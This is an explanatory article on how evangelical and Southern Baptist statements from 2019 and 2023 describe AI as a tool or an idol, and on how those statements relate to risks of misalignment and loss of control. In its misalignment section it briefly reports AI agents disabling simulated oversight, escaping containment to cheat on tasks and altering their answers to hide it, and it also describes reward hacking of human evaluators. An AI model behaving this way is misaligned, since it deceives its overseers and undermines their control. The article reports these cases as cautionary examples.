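# AI as Tool or Idol in Evangelical and Protestant Statements

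## What it means to call AI a tool or an idol

Since 2019, evangelicals and other Protestants, most of them in the United States, have published statements, resolutions, church guides and columns about artificial intelligence that often make two claims. The first is that AI is a tool, a made thing with no moral agency, meaning that it cannot be morally responsible or deserve praise, blame or judgment. The second is that the spiritual danger lies in people trusting AI as they ought to trust God, which would make it an idol in biblical terms. Researchers who study AI risk worry about systems that cause harm nobody intended, a concern that doesn't fit easily with either claim. It remains an open question whether the Protestant texts leave room for that concern or reduce every danger to people misusing a tool.

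### Who is speaking, and for whom

Protestants are Christians whose churches descend from the sixteenth-century break with Rome. An evangelical is a Protestant who stresses the authority of the Bible, personal conversion and spreading the gospel. Evangelicals belong to many denominations, and no single office speaks for them all. A joint text from their leaders, such as the 2019 evangelical statement of principles on AI, commits only the people who signed it.

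The Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, and its churches govern themselves. Its public policy and ethics agency, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), led the work on the 2019 statement. Each year the churches send voters, called messengers, to a national meeting, where they pass resolutions. Any member of an SBC church in good standing may propose one, according to The Gospel Coalition's *The FAQS*. A committee has wide latitude to consider those proposals and write its own, as Wingfield (2026) explains in *SBC Resolutions Committee wades into hot topics*, and the messengers may amend, delete or approve the results one by one.

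Convention resolutions have little formal force. The Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolutions* gives the traditional definition of a resolution as "an expression of opinion or concern", whereas a motion calls for action. State conventions pass resolutions too, and the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions warns in *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings* that people often misunderstand them. A resolution represents only the messengers in one place at one time, allocates no resources and cannot govern any local church. A resolution on AI is therefore decent evidence of what committed Baptists at a convention will vote for, but much weaker evidence of what ordinary members think, and it does not show what any church does.

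### The image of God

Christian arguments about machines often begin with Genesis 1:27, where God creates human beings in his own image. Elsewhere in the ancient Near East, people called kings and cult statues images of gods; the writers of the Hebrew Bible extended this language to all of humanity. Christians base on this verse the doctrine that humans alone among earthly creatures have a God-given likeness, dignity and calling, though they have never fully agreed on what the likeness is.

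One long tradition locates the image of God in human capacities. Augustine found it in the mind, with memory, intellect and will reflecting the three persons of the Trinity, and Thomas Aquinas found it in intellectual nature, or reason, according to *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (Theo-Puzzles, 2022). Evangelicals still teach versions of this view. Ligonier (2025), a teaching ministry in the Calvinist tradition, says the image broadly includes the capacity to know and worship God. It argues that people have intellects and wills, while a pet cannot bow before God and sing his praises, whatever thoughts and emotions it has.

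The rival reading treats the image as a status that God grants. On this view, human dignity is like a newborn crown prince's place as heir, which he holds before he can do anything a king does. RealClearReligion's *Why “Image of God” Still Matters in a Secular Age* (2025) says Genesis "grounds dignity in status rather than ability". Southern Baptist messengers took the same position in the Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023). They criticized society for basing its idea of the human on capacities instead of "divinely granted ontological status", a status that concerns what a person is, regardless of what the person can do.

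Advances in AI have made it harder to defend the first reading, which bases the image of God on abilities such as reason. *The Imago Dei in the Age of AI*, an Insights piece from the Uniting Church in Australia, observes that AI can now reason "in some sense", create, and make decisions from ethical programming, so these abilities are a weak basis for the image. Some evangelical scholars have doubts unrelated to AI. The theologian Ryan Peterson, one of four scholars Fathom discusses in *The Rise and Fall of the Imago Dei*, examined the traditional explanations and found them inadequate.

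In Christianity Today's *Moore to the Point 9-3-25* (2025), Russell Moore, who once taught Christian ethics at a Southern Baptist seminary, considers which capacities might set humans apart. He rules out moral accountability because the Bible speaks of other accountable beings, citing Paul's remark that Christians will judge angels. He doubts the capacity for relationship because people now fall in love with chatbots. Reason is the weakest candidate, in his view, since the serpent in Eden was cunning and intelligence was never exclusive to humans. Moore argues that the New Testament defines the image of God through a person, Jesus Christ. His view differs somewhat from the status reading, but neither bases human distinctiveness on anything a machine might learn to do.

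The status reading appeals to a church facing AI because it rests human worth on God's grant rather than on any ability. If worth rested on an ability such as reasoning, a machine that reasons as well as a person would either share that worth or show that reasoning was never its basis, and a human being who cannot reason, such as a newborn or someone with advanced dementia, would seem to have less of it. If worth rests on God's grant, none of this follows, and a machine could outdo every human being at every task without reducing human worth. The messengers of 2023 could therefore predict, without any sense of threat, that new technologies would "even surpass human ability in particular ways".

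But the doctrine then establishes the rank of human beings and implies nothing about how an AI system will behave, so a person who holds it can consistently believe that AI will be harmless or that it will be extremely dangerous. It also doesn't settle who counts as a moral agent. If angels must answer for their acts, as Moore's example assumes, a being can have moral agency without the standing that Genesis gives to humans, so a Christian who denies moral agency to AI needs some further reason.

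### The biblical attack on idols

In the Bible, an idol is a made thing to which people give the trust, fear or worship they owe to God. The best-known mockery of idols is in Psalm 115, which describes them as silver and gold, "the work of human hands", with mouths that do not speak, eyes that do not see, and ears, noses, hands and feet that are just as useless. Psalm 135 repeats most of these lines and adds that idols have no breath in their mouths (*Psalm 135:15–18; Psalm 115:4–8*). For Bible translators, TIPs' *idol / idols* describes idols as having "no power to act".

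The psalmist then says that those who make idols become like them, and "so do all who trust in them". The biblical scholar Greg Beale built his book *We Become What We Worship* on this idea. A review in DTS Voice quotes its refrain that "we resemble what we revere, either for ruin or restoration". People who worship blind and deaf things stop perceiving God, and in that sense become blind and deaf themselves.

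A Christian can hold that AI is merely a tool and also that people are making an idol of it. Isaiah 44 shows how the two claims fit together. In the text that Logos Bible Software gives in *Isaiah 44:10–20*, a carpenter plants a cedar, the rain waters it, and he cuts it down. He burns half the wood to warm himself, bake bread and roast meat. He carves the rest into a god, falls down before it and prays, "Deliver me, for you are my god!" He never asks himself whether he should bow to a block of wood. The prophet does not object to the fire or the bread. The same log serves as fuel and as idol, and the only difference is what the man asks of it. By this reasoning, the charge that people idolize AI depends on the claim that it is merely a tool, because the folly is in praying to something so ordinary.

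Modern evangelicals use the word "idol" for much more than statues. A 2011 Christianity Today column described renewed interest in idolatry among evangelical authors, including Tim Keller, whose list of idols includes money, sex and power, and Brian Rosner, who says idolatry violates God's "exclusive rights to our love, trust and obedience". A definition this broad can also include software.

The mockery of the statue and the warning to the worshipper describe different dangers. People who rely on a powerless idol get no help from it, as the carpenter will find when he needs rescue. People who come to resemble their idol are harmed even while they are content with it. In both passages, though, only the people act, not the carved wood.

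The warning to the worshipper resembles a view in the study of technology called non-neutrality, which holds that a technology carries values and shapes its users, whatever they mean to do with it. A family that puts a television in the dining room will probably talk less at dinner, though nobody bought it for that purpose. The Southern Baptist messengers of 2023 endorsed a version of this view when they wrote that tools come with "distinct values and purposes" and "shape us in subtle, yet meaningful ways". Non-neutrality goes further than the slogan that a tool is only as good or bad as its user, but it does not imply that a tool such as the television has aims of its own.

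### Three claims inside one phrase

People who call AI "just a tool" often mean several things at once:

- AI has no moral agency, so nobody can justly blame or punish it.
- AI has no mind, so there is no understanding or experience in it.
- AI does only what people direct it to do.

A speaker may slide without noticing from the claim that AI has no moral agency, or the claim that it has no mind, to the claim that it does only what people direct it to do, which doesn't follow from either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists among documented AI failures the citing of reduced fares for bereaved passengers where no such fares existed. Even if a chatbot that gives a grieving traveller this answer has no moral agency, and strings together likely words with no idea what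 grief is, nobody told it to invent a fare. The company had no such policy, and the traveller wanted the truth.

A defender of that last claim might answer that people built the chatbot and put it in front of customers, so whatever it does is their doing. They are responsible for what it does, and the company should compensate the traveller. But being responsible for an act is different from having directed it, and someone who wants to prevent another invented fare has to know that no instruction caused this one.

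The word "agent" adds to the confusion. In theology and ethics, a moral agent is someone whom others can hold to account. Engineers require less of an agent. For Bengio and colleagues, an AI agent is a system that can use tools and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web, "to pursue goals with little to no human oversight". Acting towards a goal in this sense requires neither consciousness nor moral agency. A chess program, for example, works towards checkmate without wanting to win. Bengio and colleagues similarly define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and they note that their definitions make no assumption about whether AI systems are conscious. The objection that a machine cannot really lie because it has no mind therefore does not refute their finding about its behaviour.

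### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use, or misuse, is harm caused by a person using AI for a bad end, such as a fraudster writing scam messages or a criminal group breaking into computers. The system may be working exactly as its user wishes. This category best fits the picture of AI as a tool in sinful hands.

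A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Many malfunctions are simply unreliability, like the invented fare. Misalignment is more specific: a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It can arise without anyone intending harm, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Developers may give the system a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Or the system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that place rather than to collect the coin.

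Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. According to Bengio and colleagues, systems would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. That tendency might come from misalignment, but it could also come from misuse, if a person instructed a system to escape control. Some experts think loss of control could plausibly lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, while others consider the whole scenario implausible.

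In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but reported that models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests. Incidents outside the laboratory followed, and on 23 September Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that in recent months agents from leading companies had acted dangerously "against instructions", escaping containment to cheat on assigned tasks and altering their answers to hide the cheating. Such conduct meets the definition of misalignment even if it never leads to loss of control. Bengio had already distinguished misalignment from misuse in July, when Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted him as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophe "either on its own or due to malicious users".

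Systemic risks arise when widespread use of AI changes human behaviour and institutions. Bengio and colleagues include among these risks automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, and loneliness in a small share of the people who use AI companions. They also describe a "passive" loss of control, in which society relies on AI for so many decisions that human control declines even though no AI system resists it. The religious warning about idols is closest to this group of risks. A preacher who tells a congregation not to trust AI as a god is describing a harm that comes from misplaced trust and can occur without a criminal or a misaligned system, so the warning can be entirely right without mentioning misalignment.

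### Tool as description and tool as demand

"AI is a tool" can be a claim that AI is only a tool, now and perhaps by nature, or a demand that people build only AI that remains one. Someone certain that AI can only be a tool has no need to make the demand. Someone who makes it concedes, at least tacitly, that engineers could build AI that no longer behaves as a tool, which leaves room for concern about misalignment.

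The demand also has a counterpart in technical research. Bengio and colleagues mention work on separating the ability to predict from the disposition to act. This work aims to build non-agentic AI that is trustworthy by design and could help oversee less trustworthy agents. Its designers are trying to make the description of AI as a tool true, which they would not need to do if it were true already.

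The two uses are easy to confuse because speakers seldom say which one they mean. "AI must remain a tool" is plainly a demand, but "AI is our tool, not our master" could be either. A reader can usually tell only by checking whether the speaker goes on to ask developers or governments to act.

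## The 2019 evangelical statement of principles

The ERLC released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington on 11 April 2019. It has a preamble and twelve articles on subjects from the image of God to warfare. Jason Thacker, the ERLC staff member who led the project, wrote in the ERLC's *Nine months later* that no Protestant group had previously laid out guiding principles on AI. Southern Baptist messengers cited the statement in their own resolution in 2023. The signers both describe AI as a tool and demand that people keep it one, sometimes in the same sentence.

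### Drafting and signatures

Russell Moore, then the ERLC's president, had thought about such questions for years. As a professor of Christian ethics, he had asked his students whether a church might baptize robots or cyborgs, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019).

The ERLC pointed to a dispute at Google to explain why Christians needed a statement. In early 2018 employees there protested Project Maven, a Defense Department contract in which AI processed drone video to help identify potential targets. Google cancelled the contract and then published principles for its AI work. The ERLC thought the episode showed a lack of moral clarity, and argued that Christians should take their framework from scripture rather than from corporations or governments. It warned that AI becomes "a very dangerous tool" when people use it without a guiding ethic.

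Thacker developed the statement over nine months (Evangel Magazine, 2022), with help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine (Religion News Service, *Evangelicals issue principles on benefits, challenges of artificial intelligence*, 2019). Dozens of people attended its release. Taylor Barkley of the libertarian Charles Koch Institute, who favours letting people try new technologies without asking permission, welcomed its aim of reducing fear about the future.

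Christianity Today counted about 65 endorsers when the statement was released. Strode (2019), in *ERLC’s AI statement voices hope, concern*, put the number at nearly 70 by the end of the month. The ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands* (2025), a guide for churches that reprints the full text, puts it at over 70. The signers included SBC president J. D. Greear, theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw, National Latino Evangelical Coalition head Gabriel Salguero, and Christianity Today editor in chief Mark Galli. Most were pastors, professors or heads of Christian organizations. Tripp Parker, a manager at Amazon, was one of the very few from the technology industry.

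### Affirmations and denials

Each article has a paragraph that begins "We affirm", another that begins "We deny", and a list of Bible references. An ERLC explainer published with the statement describes this form but gives no reason for it. American evangelicals had used it before, notably in the Chicago Statement on Biblical Inerrancy of 1978 and the Nashville Statement on sexuality of 2017. The form is useful because a denial can exclude views that an affirmation alone would allow. Almost anyone would affirm that human beings have dignity, including people who mean quite different things by it, but someone who holds a view that the signers deny cannot sign in good conscience. In Article 1, the signers affirm that God gave every human being dignity and moral agency, and deny that anyone should assign either to technology.

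The form also causes some confusion because the signers use "We deny that" both to state beliefs and to set rules. Their denial that AI will ever equal human beings in worth is a belief, while their denial that governments should use AI to infringe human rights is a rule against something governments plainly could do. Readers have to check the verb in each denial to tell whether the signers think something is impossible or possible but wrong.

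### A tool that can never be a moral agent

The main description of AI is in Article 3, where the signers call it "a tool that excels at processing data and making determinations", one that often exceeds human ability. They approve of using it to inform even moral decisions, but hold that technology is incapable of moral agency and that humans cannot cede their responsibility to "any form of AI that will ever be created".

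That last phrase covers machines nobody has yet imagined, so the signers must have based their conclusion on doctrine rather than on an examination of AI systems. In Article 1 they list moral agency among the things God gave human beings when he made them in his image, "distinct from all creation". If moral agency comes only from God, no engineer can build it. This claim doesn't need revising whenever a more capable model appears, which suited the drafters, who according to Thacker wanted the document to be "more timeless". But it can't be used to predict how any system will behave.

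The signers also write that God will judge "only humanity" for what people and their tools do. Read strictly, this fits badly with Paul's remark about judging angels, which Moore later cited. The drafters were presumably thinking only of people and machines, but the slip matters a little because it shows that the signers assumed a link between the image of God and moral agency without arguing for it.

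### Misuse

Much of the statement concerns people who use AI for bad ends. In the preamble, the signers acknowledge the risks of AI "if used without wisdom and care". They later condemn its use for sexual pleasure (Article 6), manipulating people through their data (Article 8), suppressing free expression (Article 9), and genocide, terrorism and torture (Article 10). According to Strode, Thacker explained this reasoning at the release by saying that Scripture never condemns the tool itself and that it is "human beings that are evil and sinful and broken." In a Christianity Today column that week, he wrote that the Chinese state turns tools "created for the common good" against minority groups.

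In Article 2, the signers deny that "the use of AI is morally neutral". This denial concerns the use of AI, not AI itself, so the article is not the exception it appears to be. Someone who thinks a hammer is a neutral object can agree with the denial, since driving a nail and hitting a neighbour are morally different uses. The article does not include the fuller claim of non-neutrality that the messengers endorsed in 2023.

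In the same paragraph, the signers warn against making AI an idol. They write that AI is "not worthy of man's hope, worship, or love" and cannot meet humanity's ultimate needs because only Jesus can reconcile people to God. At the release, Thacker compared modern technology to the golden calf, which the Israelites made and worshipped in the book of Exodus. People who worship an idol may mean no harm. Their mistake is to give something away, and in several other articles the signers warn against giving AI something that belongs to people.

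### Authority that people hand over

At the statement's release, Moore spoke of "the temptation to outsource moral decisions to algorithms", according to Strode's report. In Article 3 the signers deny that humans "can or should" give up moral accountability to AI. Including both words makes sense if a person can neglect a responsibility without getting rid of it; otherwise, the "should" would needlessly forbid something impossible. The "should" applies, for example, to a judge who lets software set every sentence, because she has stopped doing her job but remains accountable for those sentences.

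Article 11 applies the principle to government. The signers deny that anyone should ever delegate governing authority to AI, "even in a highly advanced state", because they believe God granted that authority to human beings alone. Their objection would apply even if an AI system governed better than people do, which makes this the statement's clearest demand that AI remain a tool. They also want the public to help shape AI policy, so that developers or governments do not set the norms by themselves.

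Article 11 depends on the word "delegated", however, and delegation requires someone to do it. Suppose a city buys software to rank applications for public housing and leaves an official in charge. She overrules it often in the first year and hardly ever by the fifth, and her successor never does. The city council never voted to give the software authority, yet the software now determines who gets housing. The signers would surely dislike this result, but it is hard to say who violated Article 11, or when.

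Article 1 has stronger verbs. The signers deny that any technology should "be used to usurp or subvert" the dominion over creation that God entrusted to humanity. The phrase "be used to" implies a human user, so the sentence does not cover a system that slips out of its operators' control without anyone directing it to. But the signers had a theological reason to object to accidental loss of control as well. If God entrusted dominion to human beings alone, they should not lose it to a machine, whether through a tyrant's plan or an engineer's mistake.

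### Behaviour that nobody intended

Article 5, on bias, leaves the most room for concern about misalignment. The signers affirm that AI, being "a tool created by humans", is inherently subject to bias, and that people must account for it, minimize it or remove it through "continual human oversight and discretion". Suppose a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions, and the program learns to rank women lower because managers once did. The programmers wanted it to find good employees, and the managers who now use it may be trying to hire more women. Nobody has misused the program. The fault came from the training data, and people will find it only by checking what the program does. The signers accept here that an AI system can do harm against the wishes of everyone involved, and the oversight they prescribe is a sensible remedy.

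Article 5 covers only part of the problem. The hiring program copies a human prejudice, but an AI system can also learn an aim that no person had, as the agent in the coin experiment did when it learned to run to a particular spot. Oversight also works well on the hiring program because the program does nothing to avoid it. The signers do not consider a system that behaves well only while someone is watching.

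In Article 10 the signers come closer to describing AI as something that acts. They write of lethal action "conducted or substantially enabled by AI", and hold that "human agents bear full moral responsibility for any actions taken by the system". The word "any" leaves no exception for actions that the commander did not intend or could not foresee. Article 3 is similarly broad, stating that God will judge people for "our actions and that of the tools we create". In both articles, the signers treat tools as able to act and hold people responsible for what the tools do.

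This is a demanding standard. If an AI-guided drone mistakes a wedding party for a convoy, the commander bears full responsibility for the deaths, even if he took every known precaution. Christian ethics normally considers knowledge and intention in judging guilt, and the signers don't explain how Article 10 fits with that. Perhaps the guilt lies in the earlier decision to deploy a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict. If so, the article is a strong argument for caution, because people who will answer for everything a system does have good reason to learn beforehand what it might do. The signers require some of this care. Legitimate authorities must continually review all military applications, and lethal action must involve "human oversight or review". The "or" weakens the second rule because it allows the review to happen after people have been killed.

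In the explainer that the ERLC published with the statement, the writer calls for moral considerations in "the behavior of artificial moral agents" and gives self-driving cars as an example. Taken literally, the phrase contradicts Article 3, but the writer was probably using "agent" in the engineers' sense. Mark Tooley, who signed the statement and spoke at its release, used similar language in Juicy Ecumenism's *Christianity, Artificial Intelligence & National Security* (2019), where he described weapons "controlled by non-human agency". Supporters of the statement could evidently talk about machines acting on their own without thinking that God would judge the machines.

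Article 2 offers another small opening. In it, the signers acknowledge the Fall, the doctrine that human disobedience to God corrupted human nature, along with "its consequences on human nature and human innovation". If sin affects innovation itself, what people build may be flawed before anyone uses it. Pride or greed, for example, might lead a company to release a system it does not understand. The signers do not develop this idea and turn instead to the ways technology can uphold human dignity. Parker, the Amazon manager, reviewed the text before publication and signed it, but told Christianity Today that it was somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the work of developing AI. His criticism is fair. Even a virtuous engineer could misjudge what a system had learned, so a theology of AI accidents would also need to discuss human ignorance.

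### Providence and the future of AI

In Article 12, the signers predict that AI will develop "in ways that we cannot currently imagine or understand" and will "far surpass many human abilities". Someone warning about loss of control could make the same predictions, but the signers say they do not fear what is to come, because God is omniscient and nothing people create can "thwart his redemptive plan for creation" or supplant humanity as his image-bearers.

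Article 12 gives believers some reason to doubt that AI will end the human race, but not that it could kill a great many people. To supplant humanity as image-bearers, a machine would have to take over a rank that only God confers, which the signers think impossible. A machine could still shut down hospitals or seize control of weapons without that rank. The reference to God's redemptive plan is harder to interpret. Most evangelicals expect Christ to return to an earth with people living on it, so they might infer that AI will never cause human extinction. But Christians who trusted in providence have lived through plagues and world wars, and few of them concluded that God's plan made such lesser catastrophes impossible.

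This belief may have a larger practical effect than its logic justifies. In the preamble the signers turn it into an instruction that Christians "must not fear the future or any technological development". Christians can obey this and still prepare for the worst. Tooley, for example, grounded his optimism in God's sovereignty and in the same remarks told Christians to prepare for "almost inevitable" disasters, though he expected these to come from misuse or abuse. But the instruction applies to any development, before anyone knows what it is. The signers also ask for very little that would reduce the danger of unintended behaviour. They mention oversight only in connection with bias and war, and they never ask developers to test a system before release or to keep the ability to switch it off.

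The leaders' comments at the time suggest that they were worried about other things. In WORLD Radio's *Artificial intelligence and human dignity*, an interview broadcast on the day of the release, Moore said his main concerns were confusion about what it means to be human and job losses from automation. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, he said that the idea of machines replicating consciousness "doesn't worry me", and that he worried more about augmented reality and sex robots. Thacker later listed "the possibility of advanced AGI systems" among the issues that were "not pressing yet". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do many or all of the intellectual tasks that humans can. It was reasonable in 2019 to regard AGI as distant. But the signers chose to write about every AI that anyone will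 ever create, so it is also reasonable to ask how well their principles fit later systems.

### Critics and defenders

The first outside experts to comment were friendly. David Brenner, an attorney and founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the statement was "a pioneering move", though stronger on theology and theory than on practical issues. Parker praised the statement for "staying in its lane" instead of attempting to be a technical paper, but wanted a more positive vision of what AI could do for society. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University wished the statement were more diverse, theologically and technologically.

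Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor, was blunter, telling The Christian Post that the statement lacked input from technologists and was short-sighted about automation. Citing a forecast of 11 to 22 percent unemployment in the United States by 2030, he warned that even an 11 percent fall in giving could halve the number of American churches in a decade. In Article 7, the signers affirm that the church has a responsibility to help care for people who lose their jobs. This answers the charge of indifference to unemployment, but not Benek's worry about whether churches that had lost their own income could help anyone.

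The most detailed criticism came in May from S. Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical who had used AI in biology, chemistry and medicine for more than 15 years. In The Wall Street Journal (2019), he called the document disappointing and compared it with the Lausanne Covenant of 1974, a major evangelical declaration that 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted after an open drafting process. The 2019 signers, by contrast, were mostly conservative American Protestants. Thacker replied in *Nine months later* that the narrowness was "by design", since the ERLC did not claim to speak for all evangelicals, much less all Christians. The title supports him, since it says only "An Evangelical Statement", but many readers would still expect a text with that name to represent more of the evangelical world than this one did.

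Swamidass also complained that almost none of the signers had expertise in AI and that they engaged with it only superficially. Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, answered him in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019). Bartlett argued that the signers needed little technical expertise because they had written almost nothing about the technology. He said their subject was the basic natures of human beings and machines, which theologians are competent to discuss. This is a good defence of Articles 1 and 3, but it works less well for the articles on bias, data and war, where the signers set rules for practice.

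Swamidass objected to one of those rules, Article 8's description of informed consent as "requisite" for the use of personal data. He pointed out that researchers can ethically waive consent in many cases, and warned that a rule without exceptions would obstruct life-saving medical research. The word appears in an aside to the drafters' main point, that consent alone does not make a use of data ethical, and they may not have had medical research in mind. But Swamidass read the words correctly, and a reviewer who worked with patient records would probably have caught the problem.

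A commenter in the online discussion *Evangelicals Take on Artificial Intelligence*, who attended a Southern Baptist church, tested the statement by replacing "AI" with the names of older inventions. Article 2 still makes sense if it denies that the use of the internal combustion engine is morally neutral, or that the engine deserves worship. This supports the charge of superficiality for Article 2. The test fails with Article 10, because nobody would say that an engine had conducted lethal actions. Most of the parts where the substitution fails leave room for concern about what AI systems do by themselves.

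Swamidass also objected to Article 12, where the signers write that "God alone has the power to create life". He took this to suggest that artificial minds are either impossible or immoral, and asked why the signers did not encourage scientific inquiry instead. He granted that the phrase traditionally expresses God's authority and does not forbid making new viruses in a laboratory. That concession weakens his objection, since the signers may have meant the phrase only in its traditional sense. The signers never mention consciousness in the twelve articles, but their supporters sometimes did. The summary of *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed*, a favourable review by Jay Richards in Mind Matters, praises the signers for doubting that computers can become "conscious moral agents". It also commends them for making their theological assumptions explicit in a debate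 where most people leave theirs unexamined.

Swamidass would have preferred a list of questions to a statement of convictions. His follow-up, *Bring The Questions of Artificial Intelligence* (Peaceful Science, 2019), quotes a fellow scientist's worry that Christians who respond before engaging with the science will produce superficial theology. Thacker thought the statement had started conversations rather than ended them. He counted over 80 mentions in major media outlets and had heard of professors at religious and secular universities who assigned it to their students. He told those who found the articles too brief or wondered why they covered sexuality that the drafters wanted a concise text with categories that Christians could apply as new issues arose.

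The exchange most relevant to unintended behaviour concerned self-driving cars. Swamidass wrote that a Tesla might have to choose between endangering its passengers and hitting a pedestrian. He thought the signers seemed to oppose delegating such decisions to AI, which could lead to needless bans on technology that saves lives. Bartlett replied that Swamidass had misread Article 3. In Bartlett's reading, the signers insist that a human being is to blame when such a car kills someone, but they do not forbid people to build one. He argued that people who program a car are "merely making the decisions ahead of time".

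Bartlett is right about what Article 3 means. His account of programming fits a car that follows written rules, such as an instruction to brake for pedestrians, but not one that learned to drive from millions of examples, since its makers may never have thought about the situation it meets. Bartlett saw this difficulty, and added that programmers who delegate decisions to "massive quantities of data" remain morally responsible. He is right about blame, but he gives up the claim that somebody made the decision ahead of time. If a car trained this way swerves into a crowd, its maker can accept all the blame and still not know why it swerved or how to prevent it from happening again.

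## The Southern Baptist resolution of 2023

In 2023, messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention in New Orleans adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They acted as a body, whereas the 2019 statement committed only the people who signed it. The resolution covers fewer uses of AI than the 2019 statement, but it calls on leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate AI carefully. It closes with a confession of God's sovereignty, which some readers could take as an assurance that AI will never cause a catastrophe.

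### Passage and purpose

About 12,800 messengers attended the meeting in June 2023. The AI resolution was the third of nine from the Resolutions Committee, and messengers approved it "overwhelmingly", according to Alford (2023) in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence*. Richard Land, who led the ERLC from 1988 to 2013, recalled in The Christian Post's *Southern Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that the national headlines went to another vote, in which messengers upheld the exclusion of several churches in a dispute over women pastors.

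Kristen Ferguson, the committee's vice chair, told Baptist Press (2023) that members had "discussed quite a bit" whether it was time for a resolution on AI. They decided it was because generative AI had suddenly become popular. Ferguson wanted to give congregations "some doctrinal framework" and show that existing Baptist teaching applied to AI. She also hoped that young Southern Baptists would take jobs in technology and build systems with "our ethical standards embedded in them", which implies that the design of AI matters as well as its use.

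Jason Thacker, who had led the 2019 project, advised the committee. He told reporters that people had long kept AI "at arm's length", and that machines doing what only humans once did could cause "a little panic". He thought such fears could distract people from the deeper question of what it means to be human. The resolution follows his priorities, as it firmly affirms human dignity in a separate statement and mentions danger only in general terms.

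In *SBC messengers adopt ‘historic’ resolution on the ethics of AI*, McWhorter (2023) reports an ERLC spokesperson's claim that the SBC was the first national denomination to pass a definitive statement on the ethics of AI. Baptist Press reported a broader belief that no faith group had issued an official statement before, but the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020. The spokesperson's claim is more plausible because it covers only votes by a whole denomination, though the ERLC had the most reason to celebrate the resolution. The resolution bound no church, but it had some practical weight because Brent Leatherwood, then the ERLC's president, said it would be the cornerstone of the agency's advocacy on AI.

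### Use and development

The Southern Baptist Convention's published text has nine "whereas" clauses, which give reasons, and seven "resolved" clauses, which state what the messengers believe or request. The verbs are a fair guide to what the messengers thought could go wrong.

| Verbs | Who acts | The messengers' point |
|---|---|---|
| utilize | anyone | Outcomes may be dangerous without godly wisdom |
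| employ | users | They should be honest and never willfully deceive others |
| develop and use | human beings | They alone bear moral responsibility, and the Fall has harmed both activities |
| develop and deploy | makers and sellers, by implication | They often seek only profit, efficiency and productivity |
| engage and shape | Southern Baptists | They should act before technology has changed their communities |
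| develop, maintain, regulate and use | civic, industry and government leaders | They should take the utmost care |

The messengers call AI's outcomes dangerous in only one sentence, which ties the danger to how AI is used. They write that AI may have "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes if not utilized with godly wisdom and discernment". Many readers will infer that wise use is safe, although the sentence does not strictly say so. Suppose a hospital buys a program to find pneumonia in X-rays, and the program has learned to recognize the portable scanner used for the sickest patients. It does well until the hospital replaces its scanners. Patients then suffer even though the doctors had a good purpose and took ordinary care. Godly wisdom may include asking what a program has learned, as a defender of the sentence could argue, but the doctors would need the developers' help to find out.

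Tripp Parker, the Amazon manager who signed the 2019 statement, had complained that it said too little about how sin affects AI development. The messengers of 2023 write that the Fall has harmed "every aspect of creation, including the development and use" of these innovations. "Every aspect of creation" covers much more than human motives. In Genesis 3, God curses the ground after Adam's sin, so that it grows thorns when he farms it for food. A theologian could argue from this that AI developers, too, will get results they never sought, however good their intentions. The messengers do not draw this conclusion, but the clause supports a Baptist's worries about misalignment more than anything else in the resolution.

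The clause about profit concerns motives, and it could cover a company that skips tests to beat its rivals, which would be carelessness rather than misuse. But the messengers mention only harm to "the dignity of our fellow image bearers", so they were probably thinking of workers and customers rather than malfunctions.

The messengers' claim that tools are not neutral has a similar limit, because they do not consider that a system might acquire an aim from its training. They say that people design tools "with distinct values and purposes in mind". This describes a gambling app well, since its makers build it to keep customers betting, but no designer had in mind the aim of the agent in the coin experiment.

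In the messengers' request to leaders, "maintain" extends the duty of care beyond a product's release, and "regulate" invites governments to act. Alford found "no dire warnings" in the resolution and thought it simply advised safeguards. Land praised it as a guide to a field with "so much lethal danger", a phrase that isn't in the resolution. The wording allows both responses because "utmost care" could mean a warning label or a ban on training the largest models, and the messengers don't say how to tell whether a developer has taken such care.

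The resolution also affirms that God's word is "more than sufficient for whatever ethical challenges" may come. Most evangelicals would agree, and the claim concerns only ethics. An engineer can learn from Scripture not to release a system she believes will hurt people, but she needs tests to learn whether it will.

The resolution calls AI a tool but does not demand that it remain one. It does not warn against idols, although it says that technology shapes "our understanding of God".

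### God's sovereignty and catastrophe

In the last clause, the messengers confess that God alone can create life, that God will decide when and how the world reaches its "appropriate end", and that no technology "will ever be able to usurp the sovereignty and power of God". The phrase "appropriate end" comes from the Baptist Faith and Message, the convention's confession of faith.

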